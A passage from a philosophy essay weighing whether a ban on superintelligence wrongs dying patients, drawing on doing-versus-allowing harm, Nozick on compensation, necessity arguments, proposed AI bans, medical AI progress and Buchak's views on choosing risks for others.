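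The figure of 170,000 is too high for this purpose. The only lives lost to a ban are those that superintelligence would have saved, and there are none if it would have killed everyone. Some of the people who die each day would also have refused the gamble. But if even 1,000 willing people a day died because of a ban, they would seem to have a serious complaint. The weaker part of the argument is the word "impose" in step 3.

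In 1978 Robert McFall was dying of a bone marrow disease, and his cousin David Shimp looked like a suitable donor. Shimp refused to donate, so McFall asked a Pennsylvania court to order him to. The judge called the refusal morally indefensible but would not order the donation, and McFall died about two weeks later. McFall never consented to his cousin's refusal. Nobody needed his consent, because he had no claim on his cousin's marrow. The neighbour can say much the same. A launch would try to save the man by endangering her, and she declines to be endangered. (Her refusal is also easier to defend than Shimp's, since donating marrow carries a risk of death far below 1%.)

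However, Shimp only refused to donate his own marrow, whereas a government that enforces a ban stops other people who want to help.

### Andreessen's charge and Barnett's sums

The investor Marc Andreessen made the harshest version of the man's complaint in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He added that any slowdown will cause deaths, and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder" (Rachyl Jones, *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, 2023). A commentator for Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives that AI might end.

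Murder normally involves killing someone and meaning to kill or seriously injure them. People who support a ban don't mean the man to die, and his neighbour would be delighted if some other drug cured him. Lack of intent alone doesn't clear them, because people can kill without intending to, as a careless driver does. But it leaves only the claim that a ban kills him, which Andreessen asserts without argument.

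Matthew Barnett (2026) makes a more careful case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He argues from the interests of people now alive, and accepts that killing eight billion of them would be extraordinarily terrible. He points out that most stories about AI causing extinction assume it will be enormously capable, and that the same capabilities could cure ageing. So he thinks whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and how much it lowers the risk of extinction. In his view, a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile, but a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point would not.

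The arithmetic supports Barnett on both examples. In expected deaths, a 10% risk of extinction is equivalent to about 13 years of deaths from all causes, and a 1% risk to about 15 months. He estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. That is too high even if AI would have saved everyone from the first day, because about 620 million people die in a decade, but his conclusion still holds with the lower figure.

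He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and a delay would barely reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. That is a good account of how engineers deal with failures that leave people alive to fix them. It could also apply to AI if small failures reliably came before large ones, but a person who doubts this has no reason to accept his estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk.

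Barnett also prefers a presumption of liberty to a presumption of caution, because governments have to use coercion to slow a technology down. The neighbour could appeal to the same presumption, since a company that endangers her without her permission is not leaving her alone. Even if Barnett's calculations are right, it follows only that a ban would be a bad policy. Governments adopt many bad policies that lead to deaths, such as setting a speed limit slightly too high, and we don't usually say that they have killed the people who die.

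### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think that killing someone is harder to justify than letting them die. Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2012) illustrates this with a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. She sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the two men in her vehicle will die, so she may drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. Two men would still live and one would die, but it seems wrong to push the boulder.

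Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, explained the difference between doing and allowing harm by looking at the sequence of events that ends in the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it. The government did not cause the man's disease, which would run its course under a ban. A disastrous launch would start a new sequence that ended in his neighbour's death. On Foot's account, the launch would do harm and the ban would only allow it, so the two are not symmetrical.

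The man dies either way, so it is fair to ask why this should matter to him. Warren Quinn's answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, is that if other people could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, you would have no real say over your body. It would belong to the community, which could use it as the balance of interests required. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown what makes the right against harm special, since he could equally have given priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

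Woollard tries to fill this gap. She argues that if other people are allowed to damage what belongs to you, or to make you use it for their benefit, it is not really yours. So people need protection from harm and some freedom not to help. On this view, the neighbour can give the man two replies. A launch would threaten her life, and a duty to accept that danger for his sake would make her life a resource for saving his.

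It can still be permissible to do harm for the sake of a greater good, but the good has to be considerably greater than the harm.

### Stopping a rescuer who is on the way

Foot's account may count too many cases of removing an obstacle as allowing harm rather than doing it. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, tested it with two cases that Woollard describes. A man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up below. In one case, the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people who are about to jump from another building. In the other, the man's enemy drags the net away. The man hits the ground both times, but McMahan thinks the firefighter lets him die and the enemy kills him.

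McMahan argues that the firefighter is withdrawing help that he himself was providing. Under McMahan's rule, someone who removes a protection merely allows harm only if they provided it and it was either not yet working or still needed something more from them. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm.

This is a problem for a government that wants a ban, because the government isn't providing the cure. Frances Kamm's view creates a similar problem. She thinks letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing, partly because the victim loses only life he would have had through your help. The years the man loses under a ban would have come from a company's help, not from his neighbour's or her government's, so in this respect a ban is worse than refusing to rescue him.

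On the other hand, the enemy in McMahan's example removes a net that is already in place and would certainly have worked. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the company is more like a firefighter still designing the net. According to Woollard, Matthew Hanser and Timothy Hall both argued that preventing someone from being saved belongs in a third category, separate from ordinary killing and letting die. A ban probably belongs there too. It needs a better justification than the neighbour would need for staying at home while someone else looked for a cure.

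She has one, because McMahan's firefighter endangers nobody and superintelligence might kill everyone. Suppose the firefighter is bringing his net in a lorry with failing brakes, and the quickest route runs through a crowded market. A policewoman blocks the road, he arrives too late, and the man who jumped dies. If the lorry was quite likely to kill people in the market, she has not wronged the man, because he had no claim to a rescue that put them in such danger. For the same reason, if a surgeon had been taking David Shimp's marrow while Shimp slept, a policeman could have stopped the operation without wronging Robert McFall.

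Kamm's view also supports the policewoman. Kamm's other reason for morally distinguishing killing from letting die is that saving the victim would have meant interfering with the person who let him die. If the policewoman had waved the lorry through, the burden would have fallen on the people in the market.

But if the chance of an accident had been one in a million, she should have let the lorry pass, and the man's family would have good reason to be angry with her. She should also have let it pass if she knew that stopping it would not make the market safer, perhaps because another lorry with worse brakes was coming down the next street. So a ban can wrong the man, even though it doesn't kill him, if the danger is tiny or the ban does nothing to reduce it.

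### Do patients have a claim to undiscovered cures?

Two readers of Bostrom's paper argued about this online in 2026. One, who wanted AI to develop faster, said that anybody who stopped a cancer cure from arriving in time would have harmed the patient, and that calling the loss a "foregone benefit" would make no difference to a patient who had died of the cancer. The other, who defended regulation, replied that patients sue the factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure, or the agency that turned down a research grant.

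The advocate of faster AI answered that the retired scientist had only declined to help, whereas a government that bans AI uses force, like someone who makes a surgeon stop operating at gunpoint. The defender of regulation agreed that the gunman would harm the patient but denied that force was the reason, because a surgeon who walked out halfway through an operation would harm the patient too. The defender argued that forcing a scientist to retire would harm the scientist, but not the people who might have benefited from the scientist's future discoveries.

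The defender of regulation conceded that anyone who dies is harmed, but held that the disease, not the regulator, is responsible. The advocate of faster AI admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

Lawsuits are a poor test, as the advocate pointed out, because a death can matter whether or not anybody can sue over it. But the defender of regulation was right that patients don't own the results of research that nobody has done. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* about a researcher who invents a drug and will sell it only on his own terms. The researcher doesn't make patients worse off by refusing to sell, because the drug wouldn't exist without him.

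The man could accept all this and still object to a ban, because he can have a right against interference without having a claim to the company's work. A reviewer who persuades a funder not to pay for a cure does more than fail to help. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay about doing and allowing harm, advises readers to be careful about commenting on grant applications that would have succeeded without their comments.

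The surgeon and the scientist differ mainly in how close they are to saving somebody. The surgeon has a particular patient on the table and knows what to do next. The scientist may never find anything, and nobody can say who would have lived if she had carried on. If police stopped a courier bringing the finished drug to the man's house, the man would be like the surgeon's patient. If they stopped an experiment that might lead to the drug after ten more discoveries, he would be one of millions who might have benefited from the scientist's work.

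At present, a ban on superintelligence would resemble stopping the experiment. It would be different if a company had already built a superintelligence that had designed a treatment for motor neurone disease. A government might still be right to shut the system down, but it would need a separate reason to keep the treatment from him, such as evidence that the drug itself was dangerous.

### Worse off than what?

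Harming someone normally means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise be. The result of the symmetry argument depends on which situation is used as the baseline for this comparison.

| Baseline | A ban's effect on the man | A launch's effect on his neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Life as it is now, without superintelligence | Leaves him where he was | Adds a risk of death |
| What will happen if governments do nothing | Takes away a chance of a cure | Adds nothing to the danger she was already going to face |
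| What each of them has a right to | Wrongs him only if he has a right to a rescue that endangers others | Wrongs her only if she has a right not to be endangered like this |

A ban can wrong people by denying them something they never had. Suppose a government had banned penicillin in 1941, soon after doctors first gave it to patients. A soldier with an infected wound would have been no worse off than he was in 1939, yet the ban would surely have wronged him. This is a problem for people who favour banning AI that might extend life, because they usually take life as it is now as the baseline and conclude that companies would be introducing a danger, while a ban would just preserve what everybody has.

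People have no claim to benefits that would reach them only through a wrong to somebody else. If police stop a woman from poisoning her rich uncle, her son loses an inheritance he would otherwise have received, but the police have not wronged him. Supporters of the gamble tend to compare a ban with what will happen if governments do nothing. Companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so on that comparison a ban takes something away from the dying, and protecting the neighbour is a favour to her at their expense. But if building superintelligence would wrong the neighbour, the dying have no claim to what they would gain from it.

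That leaves the baseline of what people have a right to, which gives sensible results for both penicillin and the inheritance. Penicillin threatened nobody who had refused it, so the soldier had a right that the government not interfere with his doctors, whereas the son had no right to the proceeds of a murder. But we can't use this baseline to decide whose rights should prevail in the case of superintelligence, because we would need to know that already to apply it. The symmetry argument therefore works only if we have already accepted that people willing to take the gamble may endanger others without their consent, which is the dispute it seems to avoid.

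Bostrom points out that doing nothing is not safe, but this doesn't settle which baseline to use. He generally calls the deaths a cost of delay, which doesn't imply that anybody has wronged the dead. Building the AI and banning it can both be dangerous, even if only building it involves somebody endangering people who have refused the risk.

### If letting die is as bad as killing

Some philosophers think there is no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. James Rachels argued for this in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his cousin too, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and does nothing to save him. Jones only lets the boy die, but he seems no better than Smith. McMahan, too, found it difficult to believe that how a person acts on one occasion could matter more than all the life that someone else will lose.

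Quinn answered cases like this by saying that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how much we should blame someone who has no justification. Smith and Jones have none, so we may blame them equally. This partly supports Andreessen. If politicians banned life-saving AI for no good reason, perhaps to please a rival industry, they might deserve as much blame as people who kill. But Quinn's answer doesn't help Andreessen against people who support a ban because they think the technology could kill everyone.

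Kamm offers a simple test of Rachels's view that letting people die is exactly as bad as killing them. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could switch it onto another track, where it would kill five others. If Rachels were right, the bystander should have no preference, but clearly she must leave the switch alone. Similarly, we should not be indifferent between launching and delaying if a launch were expected to kill exactly as many people as a delay would let die.

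Many people think that the bystander may turn the trolley if only one person is on the other track, and a defender of the gamble could argue from this that large enough numbers can justify doing harm. In 2008 Judith Jarvis Thomson came to think that turning the trolley is wrong even then, because most of us would not turn it onto ourselves and so are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. The man could reply that he would be on the track too and has accepted the danger. That makes him less of a hypocrite than Thomson's bystander, but the stranger still hasn't agreed. Thomson also thought that turning the trolley would be wrong even if the bystander couldn't sacrifice herself.

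If we reject the distinction anyway, the neighbour can no longer dismiss deaths under a ban because disease caused them. They count the same as deaths from a launch, so we have to compare the totals, as Barnett does. A year's delay is then worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, the world's yearly death rate. Someone who believes the 2023 survey's median estimate of 5%, and thinks a year of research could reduce the risk to 4%, should want the delay.

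Rejecting the distinction also weakens the man's complaint, because a government could then override his rights as readily as his neighbour's whenever doing so would produce more good overall. It would also make "a form of murder" a very common crime. If letting people die is murder, an investor who buys a second house instead of paying for malaria treatment is guilty of it many times over. Foot remarked that few of us think it as bad to withhold a donation to Oxfam as to murder someone for the price of a winter coat.

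### What would Nozick owe the dying?

Even if a ban is justified, the people who lose most by it may be owed compensation by the people it protects. Nozick gave the example of a man with epilepsy whom the government forbids to drive. He might never have had an accident, and he bears the whole burden of making the roads safer for everybody else. Nozick thought other people may stop him from driving only if they compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by helping him pay for taxis.

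Nozick argued that people can have a right to forbid something on condition that they compensate those they stop from doing it. He was replying to the objection that people either have a right to forbid it, and so owe nothing, or have no such right and should not forbid it. This principle of compensation is attractive in the case of AI because it would let the neighbour have her ban while recognising that the man loses something by it.

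Nozick suggested compensating people who have to give up a dangerous activity only if it is one that people generally engage in, that plays an important part in their lives, and that they cannot give up without serious disadvantage. He did not think a man who enjoys playing Russian roulette on strangers should be compensated for having to stop. Driving meets these conditions, but building superintelligence does not, because nobody has ever done it. The AI companies would therefore have no claim to compensation.

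The man's own claim is harder to judge. If we describe the ban as stopping medical research, it stops something common and important, and he is seriously disadvantaged. If it stops only superintelligence and leaves other medical research alone, his claim is weaker. Nozick was also thinking of people whom a rule singles out, as the driving ban singles out people with epilepsy, whereas a ban on superintelligence applies to everyone. But it hurts the dying far more than the healthy, who can wait, and that seems close enough to Nozick's concern to give him some claim.

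How much he could claim depends on what he has lost. In the earlier example, he has two years left and a successful launch would give him four on average, because a cure would probably come too late for him. If the launch carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, he could expect 3.6 years with it, so a ban would deprive him of 1.6 years, worth $400,000 at Charles Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life. If the risk were 20%, he would lose 1.2 years, worth $300,000. At 50% or more he would lose nothing, and the neighbour could tell him that the ban had done him no harm.

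If all 62 million people who die each year had a claim of $400,000, the bill would be about $25 trillion, or roughly a fifth of the world's annual output. No government would pay this. But Nozick asked only for compensation for disadvantages, which is less than the sum that would make the man as well off as he would have been without the ban. The driver with epilepsy needs a way to get around, but not enough money to make him glad that he can't drive. For the man, compensation might mean excellent nursing, security for his family, easier access to experimental drugs, and public money to research his disease without superintelligence.

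A ban takes away a chance of living longer, and people do trade such chances for money, even if nothing could compensate them for death itself. Workers take dangerous jobs for higher pay, and economists use these choices to estimate the value of a year of life. But this method works best for small risks to healthy people. Money is worth much less to someone who will probably not live to spend it, so a dying person may refuse to give up their best remaining chance for any sum, in which case no payment can make the ban acceptable to them.

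His neighbour is in the same position, because no payment would make up for her death or her children's if a launch went wrong. So the objection does not favour the gamble over the ban. It does affect what kind of help a government should offer. The man has two years to live, and a cheque to his estate would do nothing for him, so the help should reach him while he is alive.

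## Are there safer ways to the same cures?

Self-defence allows only necessary force, so a woman may not shoot an attacker whom she could stop just as surely with pepper spray. Right-to-try laws similarly require patients to exhaust the approved treatments first. If the man with motor neurone disease justifies his gamble by his need to stay alive, his case gets weaker each time somebody finds a less dangerous way to treat him.

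The safer option doesn't have to work quite as well. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in a 2012 article on necessity in self-defence and war, asked whether the extra protection from the more harmful option is worth the extra harm. If a gun would save the woman 95% of the time and the spray 90%, she should probably use the spray. If the spray would work only 10% of the time, she may shoot. Similarly, even if superintelligence offers the man the best chance of a cure, he has to show that the additional chance is worth the additional danger to everybody else.

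A government ban should likewise take no more from the man than his neighbour's safety requires. He has a much stronger complaint against a law that stops both medical AI and superintelligence than against one that stops only superintelligence.

### What the proposed bans would cover

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. The draft treaty on their book's website would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or individual calculations. Regulators could make exceptions for fields they considered safe, and the draft mentions medical technology as an example.

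Most medical systems would not need an exception. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, or 0.3% of the limit. Evo 2, a much larger model that the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA from all kinds of living things, took about 2 × 10²⁴, so it would need an exception. The ban on algorithm research might harm medicine more, because a better way to train a protein model may also be a better way to train a general one.

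The treaty has no end date. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through an eventual transition to superintelligence. The geniuses would first have to be born and grow up, so this plan would not help anyone who is seriously ill today.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it has little chance in the present Congress. Sanders's Senate office states in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A permanent ban is hard to justify as necessary. If researchers one day reduced the danger to almost nothing, other people would no longer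 need the protection, but the ban would still deny the sick any cures that superintelligence might bring.

The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that sponsors Sanders and Casar released three weeks earlier, defined the term more broadly, to include systems that merely "match" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, which arguably describes today's best general models.

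A separate pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Evo 2 used about a fifth as many operations, so the pause would not affect even very large biological models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs" (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

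The bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is a bigger problem for medicine. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one of them. They include the ability to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- deceive people
- modify its own functions
- help to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons

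Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the ban would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. The evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which says that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The criticism seems correct. Sanders and Casar could reply that they mean to stop these models because the models are already dangerous. But biologists use general models to read papers, write code and plan experiments, so the sponsors would need to show that today's models are dangerous enough to justify slowing that work.

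The trait concerning weapons could apply directly to medical AI. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, reported that they had taken software that steered new drugs away from toxicity and set it to favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. This software had no prospect of becoming a superintelligence, yet on a literal reading of the list its owners could not keep it. They might have a defence, because the bill defines a precursor as something that "could lead to" superintelligence. But the penalties go up to 20 years in prison and, as Reason points out, apply to recklessness as well as intent, so a cautious drug company might delete a useful program rather than risk a trial.

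An exemption for systems that work only on biology, with separate controls on weapons research, would remove most of this problem. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. It would come closer to meeting the necessity test because it targets the step that many researchers worry about most and would not affect a cancer laboratory's software.

### AI built for medicine

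Rentosertib is a good test of what AI can do for patients without superintelligence. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within about five years of diagnosis. The drug company Insilico Medicine used software to choose a protein to target and design a molecule to block it. It had a candidate drug 18 months after starting.

In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so luck may explain part of the difference. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient in a Phase III trial had received a dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

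AI has mostly shortened drug design, which was already a short part of development. People first took rentosertib in 2021. If regulators approve it in 2030, designing it will have taken a year and a half and testing it in people about nine years.

Drug-design software may also help more with safety than with effectiveness. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only four of ten had succeeded in Phase II, which is about normal. The samples are small and the data are getting old, but the pattern makes sense, because software can design a molecule that the body tolerates and still target the wrong protein if nobody understands the disease.

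Motor neurone disease is poorly understood in most patients. Riluzole, the standard drug since the 1990s, adds roughly three months of life. In 2023 the FDA approved tofersen for people with a particular faulty gene, who make up about 2% of cases, and some of them have stopped getting worse. The FDA had also approved Relyvrio in 2022 after one small trial, but the drug didn't work in a larger trial and the manufacturer withdrew it. The man should ask for a genetic test, but he shouldn't count on having the faulty gene.

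### Ordinary research on ageing

Yudkowsky and Soares also put their hopes in biomedical research that doesn't depend on AI, such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines. These may well save many people from particular diseases, but ageing itself is harder to treat. In 2009 American researchers found that rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take, lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth, even when treatment began late in life. But nobody has shown that rapamycin, or any other drug, makes healthy people live longer.

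Such trials are slow because researchers have to wait for their volunteers to age. The scientists behind TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, planned to follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. They then spent years trying to raise the money. A government that banned superintelligence could pay for trials like this, perhaps as part of whatever it owes the people who lose most from the ban.

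Someone who hopes to live for 1,400 years has no proven alternative to superintelligence. But a healthy fifty-year-old with that hope has time to see whether researchers find one, and he can also wait for a safer superintelligence. The argument from necessity is therefore much weaker for him than for a dying man.

### Would death rates fall before superintelligence?

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates. New treatments have to go through long trials and then take time to reach people around the world. In the meantime, such systems might make life more dangerous by helping people build biological weapons, control swarms of drones or start wars. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around then, they are more likely to rise than fall, and he treats this as a reason to keep any pause short.

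He makes an exception for a breakthrough against ageing. If doctors became confident that they could cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, people might prefer to wait 50 years for superintelligence. The first five years would carry today's risk of death and the other 45 only a tenth of it, so the whole wait would be about as dangerous as nine and a half years is now. People could start planning for a longer wait as soon as they could see the treatment coming, even before it existed.

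How much lower death rates lengthen the best pause depends on how much people discount the future. When Bostrom assumes that death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch, and discounts future years at 3%, the best pause gets only a little longer. In his model, safety research makes most of its progress early, and at 3% people are impatient to start the better life that superintelligence would bring. At a discount rate of 1.5%, people facing a very dangerous system would wait much longer.

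A reader of the paper complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. This is a fair criticism. He says only that a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, and in most of his tables he assumes that no breakthrough will happen.

Smaller improvements matter too. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. If better medicine then halved the world's death rate, the risk below which Bostrom's formula favours launching immediately would fall from about 6% to 3%. The median AI researcher puts the risk at 5%, so the formula would switch from favouring an immediate launch to favouring a delay. No drug in development will halve the death rate soon, but every advance in ordinary medicine slightly reduces the number of people who would die during a delay.

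### Would superintelligent medicine need trials?

If trials and distribution would delay cures from weaker AI, they might also delay cures from superintelligence. Bostrom's simplest model leaves out this delay, so everyone's death rate drops as soon as a launch succeeds.

The Covid vaccines are the fastest example we have. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later, even with governments spending freely and many people volunteering for trials. A cleverer designer could have saved at most two days. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

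Superintelligence might choose drugs that rarely fail, and a drug that works very well needs only a small trial. If 20 people with motor neurone disease stopped getting worse for six months, hardly anyone would ask for a placebo group of 500. Dying patients could also take the drug after Phase I under right-to-try laws. Dario Amodei argued in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but even that would be too late for most people who are dying now.

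Doctors could safely skip trials of a drug designed by a superintelligence only if they already had strong grounds to trust the system. A supporter of the gamble might say that it could predict a drug's effects so accurately that nobody would need a trial, and perhaps it could. But people who weren't sure the system was aligned would have good reason to test any drug it recommended, and a harmful effect might take years to appear. Safety researchers want the extra time to establish those grounds for trust.

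### Brain preservation

Yudkowsky and Soares last recommend brain preservation, which means storing a dead person's brain until medicine can revive them. They argue that an AI able to offer immortality could "almost surely" restore someone from a well-preserved brain. This is a reasonable argument to make to people who already believe superintelligence could do almost anything. But even a superintelligence can't recover memories that decay has destroyed, so much depends on how well the brain is preserved.

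Since 1967, cryonics organisations have stored several hundred people at very low temperatures, usually replacing their blood with a kind of antifreeze to limit damage from ice. Nobody has revived any of them. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a different method, which locks the brain's structure in place by pumping a chemical fixative through it before cooling. The Brain Preservation Foundation later awarded prizes for a rabbit's brain and a pig's brain preserved this way, after examining the connections between cells under an electron microscope.

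The fixative also kills the cells, so reviving the person would probably mean rebuilding the brain or copying its contents into a computer. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a copy would be the same person, and some patients would not regard it as survival. In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists, the median estimate was a 40% chance that a working emulation could, in theory, be made from a preserved brain's structure. Real patients would face worse odds because the brain starts to deteriorate when blood stops flowing, the family or hospital may cause delays, and an organisation has to look after the brain for decades or centuries.

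### A patient with one year to live

Suppose the man's disease has advanced and he has one year left. Superintelligence launched today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and if it goes well, it has a 10% chance of curing him in time. If everyone waits, later researchers will launch it at a 1% risk. In either case he can have his brain preserved, and a superintelligence that goes well will try to revive him if he has died.

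| Chance that preservation works | His chance of a long life if the launch is now | If the launch is later |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 41% | 40% |
| 60% | 58% | 59% |

He is better off hurrying unless preservation has at least a 50% chance of working, which is more than the median neuroscientist would give it under good conditions. But even a 20% chance removes almost half of what he gains by hurrying. With that 20% chance, he should prefer to wait if trials and manufacturing cut his chance of a cure within the year from 10% to 2%.

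Brain preservation costs the neighbour nothing and is better than no chance at all, but it isn't the easy answer that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Rentosertib won't help him because he has a different disease. Tofersen will help only if he has the mutation it targets. A drug that enters trials this month might reach him through expanded access, if the company agrees, but most such drugs fail.

A patient with one year to live may have no safer option, and in that case he satisfies the necessity condition. But the danger to bystanders must also be proportionate, and his lack of an alternative doesn't reduce a 10% risk to his neighbour and her children. There will also be someone with one year to live next year, and the year after that. If one such patient's need were enough to rule out waiting, nobody could ever wait, however quickly the danger was falling.

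## When people disagree about the risk, who may decide?

The man with motor neurone disease would accept a 20% risk of extinction, and his neighbour would refuse 1%. Both may be reasoning well, since he is dying and she is healthy with two small children. But a company can't launch superintelligence for him and not for her, so any decision will go against what one of them would have chosen.

The most cautious reasonable person, or a majority, could set the limit on acceptable risk for everyone. Or each company able to build the system could decide for itself, which is roughly what happens now.

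### Choosing for a stranger

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. You might reasonably choose heat for your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for his if you don't know how he feels about risk. If you chose heat, people could criticise you even if he turned out to have a spasm.

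Her Risk Principle generalises this. Someone choosing for another person should follow that person's actual attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have.

If you were buying ice cream for someone and learned that most people prefer chocolate, you would have a reason to buy chocolate. But learning that most people would take a certain risk would not persuade Buchak to take it for him if a sizeable minority would refuse. She thinks we owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up badly off than to someone who merely misses a benefit, and telling a man in agony that it might have been a spasm is a weak justification.

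The word "reasonable" keeps the principle from forbidding everything. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car crash may be consistent, but Buchak thinks such a person gives the worst case too much weight. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) cites Buchak's rough limit on reasonable risk aversion, which is caring about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half. At that limit, a benefit with a 50% chance of occurring counts for a sixth of its full value instead of half.

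The table applies this limit to the gamble. In Buchak's theory, a gamble is worth its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on it, with each improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. If that chance is q, one simple weight that fits her limit is q^2.6. The table treats life expectancies as fixed amounts, counts every year equally, and assumes that the alternative is never having superintelligence.

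| Who is choosing, and what a safe launch offers | Break-even risk on average years | Break-even risk with the most cautious reasonable attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, a certain 1,400 years | 96% | 72% |
| Neighbour, a certain 20 extra years | 29% | 12% |
| Neighbour, a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years | 73% | 2.5% |
| The man, a certain cure and 20 extra years | 91% | 60% |
| The man, a one-in-ten chance of that cure | 50% | 1% |

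Caution makes little difference when the reward is certain and enormous, but it matters much more when the reward is doubtful. If the neighbour thinks there is only a one in ten chance that superintelligence would give her 1,400 years, her refusal to accept a 1% risk is close to what Buchak would call reasonable, even before she considers her children.

Under the cautious rule, the man's limit falls from 50% to about 1%, because a cure in time is a long shot for him and a very cautious person gives long shots almost no weight. He can fairly object that this lets cautious people decide for desperate ones. People with little to lose have the best reasons to take long shots, and the rule leaves those reasons out.

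Buchak would not apply the default to him if he were the only person affected, because we know what risk he would accept. But we also know what risk his neighbour would accept. If we apply the Risk Principle to each of them separately, we should launch for him but not for her. Mogensen points out that the principle covers only choices made for one person, not for a group.

Mogensen discusses one way to extend it, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Pettigrew would average the attitudes to risk of everyone affected, giving more weight to the cautious, and use the result to judge the total outcome. The man's view would then count, but less than his neighbour's. Mogensen objects that this can lead us to choose an option that everyone affected thinks is worse for them. The proposal also gives an odd result in the earlier comparison between a 5% chance of extinction and a lottery certain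 to kill 400 million people. The lottery's death toll is fixed, so the total involves no risk and the group's caution has no effect, even though each person faces a 5% chance of death.

Mogensen would rather judge each person's prospects by that person's own attitude to risk, and then combine them. He says ignoring someone's attitude is like paternalism, because it means acting for their sake without treating their wishes as decisive. This criticism applies to a company that launches for the neighbour's good, but not to a government that stops a launch to protect the neighbour, since the government isn't acting for the man's sake.

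Buchak also uses caution to argue that society should give extra weight to people who are worse off. (*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, a 2020 reply, objects that her method can also override what everyone wants.) The man might claim this extra weight because he is dying. But if a launch failed, a child of six would lose nearly all of her life, leaving her worse off than a man who had already lived sixty years.

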